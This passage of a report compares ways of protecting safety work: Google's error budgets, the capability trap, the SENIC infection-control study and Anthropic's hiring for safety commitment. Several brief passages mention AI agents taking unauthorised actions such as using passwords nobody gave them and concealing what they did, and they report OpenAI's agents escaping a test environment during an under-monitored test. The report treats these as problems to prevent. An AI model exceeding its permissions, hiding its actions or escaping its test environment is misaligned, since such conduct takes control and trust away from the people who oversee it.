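Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs in many places is rarely down everywhere at once. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a template for an imaginary game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% target, it may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more than that, the team halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must analyse it in writing and commit to at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

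Google judges product teams largely on speed and SREs on reliability. The error budget keeps both goals but pauses a product team's launches when its service has had too much downtime. Suppose a bad release takes a service down for 30 minutes on 1 June, and another takes it down for 15 minutes on 10 June. The total of 45 minutes is 1.8 minutes over budget. If the budget covers the previous 30 days, the team can't launch again until 1 July, three weeks later, when the first outage no longer counts. If the team had tried the second release on a few users first and kept the damage to the equivalent of 10 minutes of full downtime, it could have kept launching.

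In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, two tasks that used to compete now help each other. Google says that product teams become "self-policing" and ask for more testing when the error budget is nearly gone. SREs also have no grounds to block a release while some of the budget remains, which is one answer to the worry that testers with a veto would object to almost everything.

The policy's details affect the incentive. If the budget resets every calendar quarter, an outage in the first week can block a team's releases for nearly three months, while the same outage in the last week blocks them for a few days, so Google (2018) recommends a rolling period. It also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Some policies are more lenient. Under one set of thresholds that Google has published,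 SREs first ask the developers for help, and block releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

*Embracing Risk* mentions that a product team can also escape a freeze by lowering the target. Going from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the monthly downtime allowance from 43 minutes to 3.6 hours. Google also concedes that a product team may not accept a long freeze unless its own managers insist on it. The rule therefore still depends on people to enforce it, but its advantage is that a manager who wants an exception has to ask for one.

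These accounts come from the people who run the system. They don't report how often Google freezes releases, and Google does not appear to have compared similar services with and without error budgets. They are good evidence that a large company can operate such rules, but weak evidence of how many outages the rules prevent. Google's practice has changed since 2016. Beyer, Jones and colleagues published a completely rewritten edition of the handbook in October 2026.

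### Why output falls before it rises

Even sensible managers often fail to protect time for prevention without a rule, and Repenning and Sterman explain why. A team that is behind can work more hours or improve the way it works. More hours help at once. Improvement has longer-lasting benefits, but they take months to appear in a simple process and sometimes years in product development. When people have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance and training. Output holds up for a "grace period", then falls, and managers demand still more hours. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the "capability trap".

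Managers in the trap tend to conclude, wrongly, that pressure works and that their staff are the problem. In one of the article's examples, managers press for six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff gain two of those hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from prevention and training. The managers see only the six hours, so they think pressure worked three times as well as it did, and when output drops months later they blame the staff. Staff also have reason to hide problems. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come out first.

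Getting out of the trap reduces output at first. A team of ten engineers might have four on repairs and six on new features. If it moves two from features to prevention, each month of prevention frees a quarter of an engineer from repairs.

| Months after the change | Repairs | Prevention | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
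| 12 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A manager who judges the change after six months will see fewer features than before and may cancel it, two months before it breaks even. Repenning and Sterman describe companies that dropped one improvement method after another in this way. A fixed rule is most useful in those early months, when the figures still look bad.

Their best industrial evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 the company found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, a Du Pont manager, built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game in which employees run a plant and see what happens when they postpone maintenance. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the programme, the average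 time between pump failures rose 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell 20%. At 23 comparable plants that did not adopt it, the time between failures rose 5% with each doubling, and costs rose 7%.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same programme in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers who had played the game expected this and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters.

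Du Pont's comparison group makes its evidence stronger than a success story alone. But nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and those with keener managers may have joined first. Lima had no comparison group. Its workers also had an unusual reason to try hard after BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which another company bought in 1998. Much of the Lima data comes from conference papers by people involved in the programme.

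Success did not protect the programme at Du Pont either. A member of the modelling team predicted that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away", and company-wide staff cuts then limited the programme's expansion. An AI safety team that prevents incidents for two years could easily face similar cuts.

### What an AI company could count

Error budgets suit outages because outages are frequent, easy to count and mostly reversible. A service that fails for ten minutes comes back, and its engineers can learn from the failure. A company couldn't sensibly set a monthly allowance for an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, because the harm might happen only once, be hard to trace to the model and be permanent.

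Google accepts this limit. *Introduction* argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. In a later article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers wrote that error budgets had worked well for simpler web services, but that some of the company's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data. Setting the error budget at zero for these losses would stop releases only after one had happened.

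For such losses, the engineers look for "hazard states", conditions in which an accident could happen but hasn't yet. In their example from 2021, a program that trims unused computing quotas received wrong figures for a critical service and scheduled a cut that would take the service's quota far below what it needed. The program held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google could have prevented the accident during those weeks, but a count of past outages would not have revealed the danger.

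An AI company could base a budget on near misses. Suppose its agents carry out two million internal tasks a month, and it allows one unauthorised action, such as using a password nobody gave them, per 100,000 tasks. The budget would be 20 a month, and after the 21st the company would stop releasing more capable agents until the rate fell.

The main difficulty is that a team could stay within this budget by watching its agents less closely. Software can count failed requests fairly easily, but an agent may conceal what it did. Near misses also differ in seriousness. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a contacts service that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else, and says that in the second case Google might take the whole service down. An AI company would likewise need to stop a release the first time certain near misses occur, even if budget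 remains.

The cap on routine work is easier to apply to AI testing, because it doesn't depend on counting harm. For people who test AI models, toil means running the same tests on every release. A team of 12 has 156 person-weeks in a quarter. If each release takes 12 person-weeks to test, six releases use 46% of the team's time and ten use 77%. Ten releases leave little time to invent tests for dangers that nobody has thought to check. Under a 50% cap, a company planning ten releases would have to hire more testers, borrow engineers from product teams or postpone some releases. It should not hand the excess work back to the developers, as Google does, because they would then be judging their own model.

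### Testing time at AI companies

Reports suggest that testing time at OpenAI has had little protection from release dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one who called the change "reckless".

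OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing Obsolete, an AI newsletter, to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Less testing time isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but a few days may not be enough to investigate a surprising result. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to know "what we had promised, if we had done it". If staff don't know how much testing time the company has promised, they can't object when a manager shortens it.

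*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. They warned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This exchange is better evidence that pressure to release contributed to the Hugging Face break-in than the missing compute is, although closer monitoring might still have missed the agents. If a rule had banned running such tests without monitoring, the two employees could have cited it instead of only giving their opinion.

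Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, besides delaying the pretraining of its next model, has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Like Google's freezes, the pause holds back releases for the sake of prevention. But Anthropic's chief executive decided on the pause, while an error budget sets in advance what will stop and restart releases.

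A company that stops alone also risks losing ground to its competitors. Google's product teams have common managers who can impose the same rule on all of them, but competing AI companies have no common manager. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead (quoted in Quartz, 2026). It has proposed that the leading companies slow down together to gain time for alignment work, according to a summary by Fudan University.

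No AI company appears to have published a rule that caps its safety staff's routine work or guarantees them a minimum testing period. There are no data on whether reserving staff time, testing periods or compute at an AI company reduces harm. Companies could start collecting such data by recording the day of testing on which testers found each serious fault. A shorter period may be enough if testers given four weeks find most faults in the first three days, but if they are still finding serious ones in the fourth week, the company is probably releasing its models too early.

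## Hospitals: what a minimum number of infection-control staff achieved

In the 1970s the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, measured what happened to patients when a hospital had a dedicated safety team of a certain size. AI companies lack this kind of data. The hospital teams worked to prevent nosocomial infections, which patients catch in hospital while being treated for something else. Infection-control programmes brought in no revenue, and hospital managers could not tell whether they were worth the money.

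### How the study counted infections

The Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) had two main parts. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, a 1992 summary, researchers surveyed every US hospital in 1976 about its infection-control programme. Reviewers also checked the records of more than 339,000 patients at 338 randomly selected hospitals for infections of the urinary tract, surgical wounds, lungs and bloodstream. *Nosocomial infections in U.S. hospitals, 1975-1976*, by Haley, Hooton and colleagues, gives the mid-1970s sample as 169,526 patients, about half the total. The study compared each hospital's infection rates in 1970 with its rates in the mid-1970s.

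A hospital that hires an infection-control nurse starts to find infections that nobody noticed before, so its own count can rise while its patients get safer. SENIC avoided this problem because its reviewers read patient records the same way in every hospital, with or without a programme.

A new programme might still have led doctors to write fuller notes, which would have helped the reviewers find more infections. Haley, Hooton and colleagues (1980), in *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program*, tested this at one hospital. They tracked infections directly, both before the hospital started its first programme and two years later. Reviewers then looked for the same infections using only the records, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two periods. The test covered only one hospital, but few companies check a safety metric this carefully.

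### A third fewer infections

Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) reported the main result. Hospitals reduced their infection rates by 32% if their programmes had these elements:

- organised surveillance (routinely looking for infections) and vigorous efforts to control them
- at least one full-time infection-control nurse per 250 beds
- a physician trained in infection control
- reports to surgeons on the infection rates of their patients' wounds

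In hospitals without effective programmes, the infection rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. These comparisons take account of other differences between the hospitals and their patients.

The table is for a hospital that would have 1,000 infections a year with no programme. It applies the 32% and CDC's estimates of how many infections American hospitals were actually preventing.

| Programme | Infections | Prevented |
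|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| National average, 1976 (6% prevented) | 940 | 60 |
| National average, 1983 (9% prevented) | 910 | 90 |
| Full programme (32% prevented) | 680 | 320 |

Adding the 18% to the 32% and crediting the programme with halving infections probably counts some of the benefit twice. Haley, Culver and colleagues wrote that hospitals were preventing 6% of infections and could prevent another 26% if all of them adopted the full programme. These add up to 32%, so the 32% already seems to be measured against what would have happened without a programme.

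The programme also paid for itself. CDC put its cost at $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, and the national cost of infections at about $4 billion, or roughly $2,000 per infection. CDC's figures imply about two infections per bed per year, so the hospital in the example would have around 500 beds and need two nurses. The programme would cost it $120,000, which it would recover by preventing 60 infections. Preventing 320 would avoid about $640,000 in infection costs.

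Once insurers began to pay a fixed price per case, the hospital had to cover the cost of treating an infection, so it kept most of that saving. An AI company has a weaker financial reason to prevent misuse when the victim of a fraud bears the loss.

### Was it the nurses?

SENIC does not give a separate figure for the nurses' contribution. Someone has to count infections before anyone can report them to surgeons, and the nurses did much of the counting, so the effects of staffing, surveillance and feedback are hard to separate. The best combination also differed by type of infection, and included reports to surgeons only for wound infections.

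Only 0.2% of hospitals had programmes that were effective against all four types of infection, and 0.2% of 338 hospitals is less than one. The 32% reduction therefore probably comes from a statistical model that combined the results for each type of infection, rather than from an average over hospitals with the complete programme. *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries* (Hussein, Mavalankar and colleagues, 2011) likewise describes 32% as the maximum reduction, based on regression modelling.

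What hospitals did next suggests that the number of nurses was not enough. Between 1976 and 1983, the share of hospitals with one nurse per 250 beds rose from 22% to 57%, according to Haley, Morgan and colleagues, in *Update from the SENIC project*. But only 15% had a trained physician, and the share that monitored surgical wounds fell from 90% to 79%. Hospitals had adopted the part of the programme that is easiest to count. The estimated share of infections prevented rose by only three percentage points. (CDC's account suggests that this estimate applied SENIC's findings to the newer survey, without a fresh count of infections, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

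Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021) later tested surveillance and feedback more directly in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*. The 29 community hospitals in their experiment already monitored surgical infections. The researchers added a statistical method for spotting increases early, introducing it to different groups of operations in random order until all had it. The method led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 under the usual system. In 90% of the 502 infections analysed in these investigations, staff had departed from at least two of ten recommended practices.

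The new method helped the investigators find many more problems, but infections did not fall. There were 0.87 per 100 operations with the method and 0.79 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stohs still calls the method promising in *Sound the alarm*. Every hospital had some surveillance, so the trial does not show that surveillance is useless. But somebody also has to persuade surgeons and ward staff to work differently. That may be why SENIC's effective programmes included a physician, since other doctors are more likely to listen to one.

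### Hospitals chose their own programmes

According to CDC's history of the field, hospitals built and managed their own infection-control programmes. CDC did not assign them, so a hospital with keen managers might both hire more nurses and keep cleaner wards. Comparing each hospital with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences, such as an old building, but not the effect of a determined new director who arrived at the same time as the nurses. A hospital that started a programme after an unusually bad year would probably have improved without it.

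Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the existing ones are small. Thandar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections*, found nine trials and could combine the infection figures from three. Patients covered by an infection-control team had 35% fewer infections on average, close to SENIC's figure, but the plausible range ran from 55% fewer to 7% more. Thandar and colleagues conclude that there is no significant evidence of an effect, but they rate the certainty as very low, so the result doesn't show that the teams are ineffective.

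Infections were 48% lower in the two trials where teams carried out surveillance, but the difference was 2% in the one trial where teams only trained staff and monitored their practices. With so few trials, this contrast may be due to chance.

The other objection is that hospitals have changed. SENIC compared full programmes with weak ones or none, at a time when many hospitals had barely begun infection control. Every American hospital that takes Medicare patients must now have a programme, so today's managers need to know how much difference it would make to add, say, a fifth nurse to a team of four.

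### Do more staff still mean fewer infections?

*Infection preventionist staffing levels and rates of 10 types of healthcare-associated infections* (Clifford, Newhart and colleagues, 2022) covers almost nine years at a 528-bed teaching hospital. "Infection preventionist" is the current name for an infection-control nurse, though some now come from other professions. The number of preventionists varied from two or fewer to eight. Rates of eight of the ten types of infection were highest when staffing was lowest. But the hospital also had no certified preventionists or specialist physician in those periods, so headcount and expertise fell together. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, rose when there were fewer ward nurses, even though infection-control staffing had improved.

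Comparisons between hospitals have had mixed results. The Association for Professionals in Infection Control and Epidemiology (APIC) studied 390 hospitals and judged 79% of them understaffed. *Hospitals that are Understaffed for Infection Prevention and Control Have Higher Rates* (2024) reports that 25% of the understaffed hospitals had high rates of urinary infections from catheters, compared with 7% of the rest. APIC's president said the study "lays to rest any doubt" about the need for staff. That claim is too strong for a comparison at a single point in time, because hospitals that can afford more infection-control staff can probably afford more of everything else. APIC also has an interest in the result, since it represents the profession.

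*Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* reports the opposite pattern, in which hospitals with more infection-control staff per bed recorded more infections. The researchers suggest that larger teams find more of the infections that occur, or that hospitals with many infections hire more staff in response. Poor detection can make a hospital look safe. At one hospital described in *Effects of Expanding Infection Control Team Functions on Device-Associated HAIs*, the internal medicine ward routinely used urinary catheters but had recorded no infections from them. The hospital's infection-control team concluded that it was missing cases.

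Carilion Clinic, a Virginia hospital group, went from 11 infection preventionists in 2020 to 24 in 2023. CMM's *Infection Rates Plummeted When Hospital Hired More Infection Preventionists* (2025) reports that catheter-related urinary infections fell by 57% and central-line infections by 16%. But Carilion had no comparison group, and it started hiring during the Covid-19 pandemic, when infection rates rose across the country. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the new staff.

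Adding staff probably still helps, particularly where a team is very small. But none of these later studies assigned staffing levels at random, and nobody has repeated SENIC's independent review of records on a national scale. Pogorzelska-Maziarz, Monsees and colleagues (2025) say in *Infection Preventionist and Hospital Epidemiologist Staffing in Acute Care Hospitals* that there is little data on what level of staffing is effective.

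### From 250 beds to 69

Professional advice now calls for far more preventionists than SENIC's ratio. Two at a 528-bed hospital would almost meet the old standard, but Clifford and colleagues call that level "critically low". *Performance Improvement in Healthcare Facility Measles Management*, a 2026 paper on staffing by Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, reports that current American recommendations range from one per 100 beds to one per 69, depending on a hospital's size and how ill its patients are. In their 2025 survey, hospitals averaged one per 103 beds, and the largest had only one per 133.

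The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025) argues that a staffing ratio based on beds alone is no longer useful, because a transplant unit needs far more attention than a general ward and much care now takes place outside hospital. It recommends that a physician and an infection preventionist lead each programme together, with access to senior executives. It also recommends that a 250-bed hospital fund at least half of a physician's time, although this figure is based largely on expert opinion.

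Some of the advice concerns protected time. Physicians who get only a few paid hours for infection control tend to advise the programme instead of leading it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs requires the physician's infection-control duties to be independent of their clinical workload.

Talbot and colleagues also want the performance goals of other departments to include infection control. They give the example of a cleaning department that puts speed first, where staff get rooms ready quickly for the next patient but may not have time to disinfect them. An extra preventionist can do little about that while the cleaners' managers reward speed. This is the multitask problem again, this time outside the safety team.

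### What AI companies could measure

The 338 hospitals in SENIC did similar work but had very different infection-control programmes. Infections were common and still are. About 1 in 31 American hospital patients developed one in 2015. The reviewers applied the same definitions at every hospital. *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections* (Gaynes, Richards and colleagues, 2001) describes what CDC's later monitoring system needed, including standard definitions, rates adjusted for patients' risk, and confidentiality for participating hospitals.

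Comparing the safety teams of leading AI developers would reveal little, even if they all published comparable staffing figures, because there are only about a dozen of these companies and they differ in so many ways. They have no common definition of a harmful incident, and outside reviewers normally cannot read a random sample of their records. The worst harms these companies worry about are also far too rare to count.

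Other AI harms are frequent enough to study, including account misuse, such as fraud and spam, and safeguard failures, where a model answers a request it should refuse. Unauthorised actions by AI agents may also be frequent enough. A company could study these harms by comparing its own product teams, and an outside researcher could compare the many businesses that build products on the same model.

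Suppose a company has 40 products and assigns an extra safety engineer to 20 of them at random. Six months later, independent testers send each product 1,000 harmful requests. If safeguards fail 5% of the time, the 20 products without an extra engineer would have about 1,000 failures in total. If the engineers were as effective as SENIC's full programme, the 20 products with one would have about 680. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance unless the products differed enormously. The testers would have to keep their requests secret, because otherwise a team could fix only those particular failures.

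Failures at an AI company are more likely than infections to share a cause. Within a day, one new trick can defeat the safeguards of every product built on the same model, so 1,000 failures may reflect only a few weaknesses. The testers should therefore count distinct weaknesses as well as failures. Even a clear result would apply only to the harms they had counted. In SENIC, different measures worked best against different infections. Similarly, engineers who reduce account fraud may not make the model any harder to steal.

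## Anthropic: hiring for commitment to safety

Extra safety engineers help only if they look for the right problems and speak up about what they find, which depends partly on whom a company hires. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, has used its safety mission to recruit more openly than any other leading AI company. Its interviewers ask every candidate about values, including candidates for jobs outside safety research.

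### The security mindset

The idea of a safety mindset draws heavily on computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) describes opening an ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to send off for some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while good security people can't help thinking about how to make them fail.

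Schneier suspected that this habit is much harder to teach than a technical subject such as cryptography. But he admired a University of Washington course that tried to teach it by having students write security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether a thief could do the same. If a course can teach the habit, a company can develop some of it in people after hiring them.

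Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers already plan for failure. Another reader replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as floods and lightning, while security people plan for an opponent. An AI agent that hunts for a password to finish its task is more like an opponent than a natural hazard.

A reader also asked how the security mindset differs from a criminal one. Schneier replied that the two are very similar and that the difference is "how you act on it". An interviewer who finds that a candidate is brilliant at breaking things therefore still doesn't know how the candidate will use that skill.

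### Foresight, concern and readiness to object

A safety mindset combines skill at foreseeing failure, concern about the harm and readiness to object despite personal risk. People can have any one of these without the others. An engineer who lacks concern may notice that a chatbot could help a stalker and ship it anyway. A concerned engineer who lacks foresight may worry about the wrong danger. Some of the responsible-AI staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had both foresight and concern, but thought loud objections would damage their careers.

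An interviewer can test foresight by giving candidates a system to break. Concern is harder to test because anyone can easily express it. The best evidence of readiness to object is probably a time the candidate has already done so, because an interviewer can ask what the candidate lost by objecting and who could confirm the account.

Personality questionnaires are a poor way to screen for commitment to safety. Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety*, pooled earlier studies and found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely at work, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely. Agreeableness mattered most. But this research is about workplace accidents, which agreeable people help prevent by following the rules and looking out for colleagues. Holding up a colleague's launch takes some willingness to be disagreeable,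 so a company that screened for agreeableness might hire people who work safely but would not stop an unsafe product.

Beus and colleagues also found that workers' perceptions of how seriously their workplace took safety explained more of their behaviour than personality did.

### How Anthropic chooses people

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's job postings ask for 200 to 400 words on the question "Why Anthropic?" Some candidates then do a take-home assessment, and interviews are by video. Technical candidates write code and talk about what motivates them. For other roles, Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes a conversation about how candidates think and what draws them to the work, and asks for "a genuine interest in the mission".

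All candidates also have a culture interview. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024) that the company has held one "since day one". She advised other founders to write down their values and assess candidates against them, because otherwise interviewers hire people like themselves. In January 2026 she said that the interview looks for commitment to the mission, integrity and collaboration, among other things (Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*). To judge integrity, interviewers want to know whether candidates have made difficult decisions to stand up for their values.

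Axios' *Scoop* (2026) includes an account from an applicant who was asked in an interview how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue, and a former employee said that Anthropic suggests the questions without fully scripting them. This allows a natural conversation but makes candidates' answers hard to compare.

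The interview seems to cover concern and readiness to object. Asking about a past decision is a good idea for the reason given above, but the question about the stock lets candidates give a noble answer without giving anything up. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly said they would not welcome the stock falling to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If interviewers mark such answers down, they are rewarding candidates for saying what the company wants to hear rather than for integrity.

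None of these accounts mentions a test of foresight, though technical interviews may include one. Anthropic also looks for modesty. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, told Burleigh (2026) that "ego just gets in the way of stuff" (*The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*). People with little ego may find it easier to admit their own mistakes but harder to insist that a more senior colleague has made one. However, Daniela Amodei says staff are expected to raise disagreements directly.

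SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through public data, estimated in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. This is weak evidence that the culture interview works, because the people counted had joined by 2023, when Anthropic was small, and had a financial reason to stay as its value rose. DeepMind also did almost as well, though it puts less emphasis on a safety mission when it recruits.

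### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a public post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

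Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Two current employees publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the most senior employees at AI companies are the most concerned. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

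Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The AP's report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

If Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are right, Anthropic has hired people who care about safety, but, as in the effort model, their concern hasn't kept them from building much the same thing as the company's rivals. Many Anthropic staff apparently believe that the most careful company has to stay in front. People who believe this see release work as safety work, so the more they care about safety, the harder they work on the next model.

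Coxon was also ready to object, a trait that a culture interview should select for, but Anthropic lost him within months. OpenAI has had similar departures. It is a better sign that Hubinger and Marks could speak as they did while employed at Anthropic.

### The pause commitment and the November statement

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be right, but it applied equally in 2023, when there was less money at stake.

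On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February decision. The signatories, who disagree about a great deal, include Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting faster AI development.

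Anthropic's usual defence is that a careful company at the front leads others to be more careful. As an example, Daniela Amodei says that people interviewing at both Anthropic and its competitors told the competitors they would be more interested if there were an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, and that the competitors then formed such teams. If she is right, safety-minded applicants can influence companies they never join. This is her own account, though, and competitors had other reasons to study their models.

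She also told an audience at Stanford that safety and revenue rarely conflict, but that the tension is now "about time", according to McDowell (2026). Her example was Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from general release because of its hacking ability. Axios says it isn't clear whether such decisions cost the company anything overall. After Anthropic lost government contracts in a dispute with the US military, its app topped the American charts.

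The six-week delay to its next model is stronger evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it is odd evidence that the culture interview works. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. It then slowed down on its own because its chief executive decided to, and he could have decided otherwise with the same staff.

### Growth, coaching and shares

Anthropic grew from seven people to about 2,500 by January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

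He has reason to worry even if the interview is as good as ever. Suppose 80% of committed applicants pass it, and so do 30% of those who only claim to be committed. In the table, 1,000 people apply each time.

| Applicants | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, obscure company (600 committed) | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Famous company (200 committed) | 160 | 240 | 40% |
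| Famous company, and coaching helps half the others pass | 160 | 400 | 29% |

The interview is the same in the first two rows, but the applicants have changed because a company worth more than a trillion dollars attracts people who would not have considered working there before.

Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages candidates to research the company and practise their answers with Claude, though not to use it in a live interview unless told otherwise. This is fair to people who can't afford a coach, but it also means that a well-phrased answer about the mission is no longer much evidence of commitment to safety.

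Shares give even employees who were sincere when they joined a financial reason not to argue for a long delay. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. An employee with $3 million in shares who thinks a delay would cut the price by 5% would expect to lose $150,000 if it happened, a loss they didn't face when they expressed the same view at their interview.

Hiring altruists does not fully remove the financial incentive to take risks. Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares one for one, up to 25% of their grant, but someone who plans to give everything away still wants a high share price, because the charity will get more. People may also accept a risk more readily when the money would buy malaria nets than when it would buy them a bigger house.

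The share sale may also make hiring matter to who controls Anthropic. The filing for the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a trust that can elect most of the board and is meant to help balance profit with the company's public purpose. It also describes a class of stock that gives employees votes on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the culture interview affects control of the company because it helps select those employees. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, which is hard to reconcile with asking applicants whether they could accept the stock going to zero.

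### Career prospects in Zambia, pay in Uganda

Two field experiments in health care tested whether ambition and money drive out commitment, and at first sight they disagree.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, studied recruitment for a new community health job in Zambia. The advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less socially motivated on average, but only among the less able, who were unlikely to get the job. The extra applicants at the top were more able and just as socially motivated. The health workers hired through the career advertisements made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower. Everyone hired had the same job and pay, so the difference came from who had applied.

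Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what people in Uganda heard about likely earnings from a new job as a village health promoter. Higher figures brought in more applicants and filled more vacancies. They also made the job seem less useful to the community and put off the most socially motivated people, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

Both results can be true, partly because the advertisements gave different impressions of the jobs. A career in public health is still public service, whereas high earnings made an unfamiliar job look more commercial. The selectors in Zambia could also pick able people who cared, while the employer in Uganda had less choice because some vacancies would otherwise have stayed empty.

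Anthropic is closer to the Zambian case, since it has plenty of applicants and its work and pay are already well known. It can pay well without hiring people who don't care about safety if it can tell which able applicants do, but the table above suggests that this is hard. The two cases differ more in what talent and ambition lead to. They helped children in Zambia because a health worker who makes more visits does more good, but an able and ambitious AI researcher may simply make models more capable sooner. Neither experiment measured whether recruits would stop a project that was going wrong.

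### When everyone agrees

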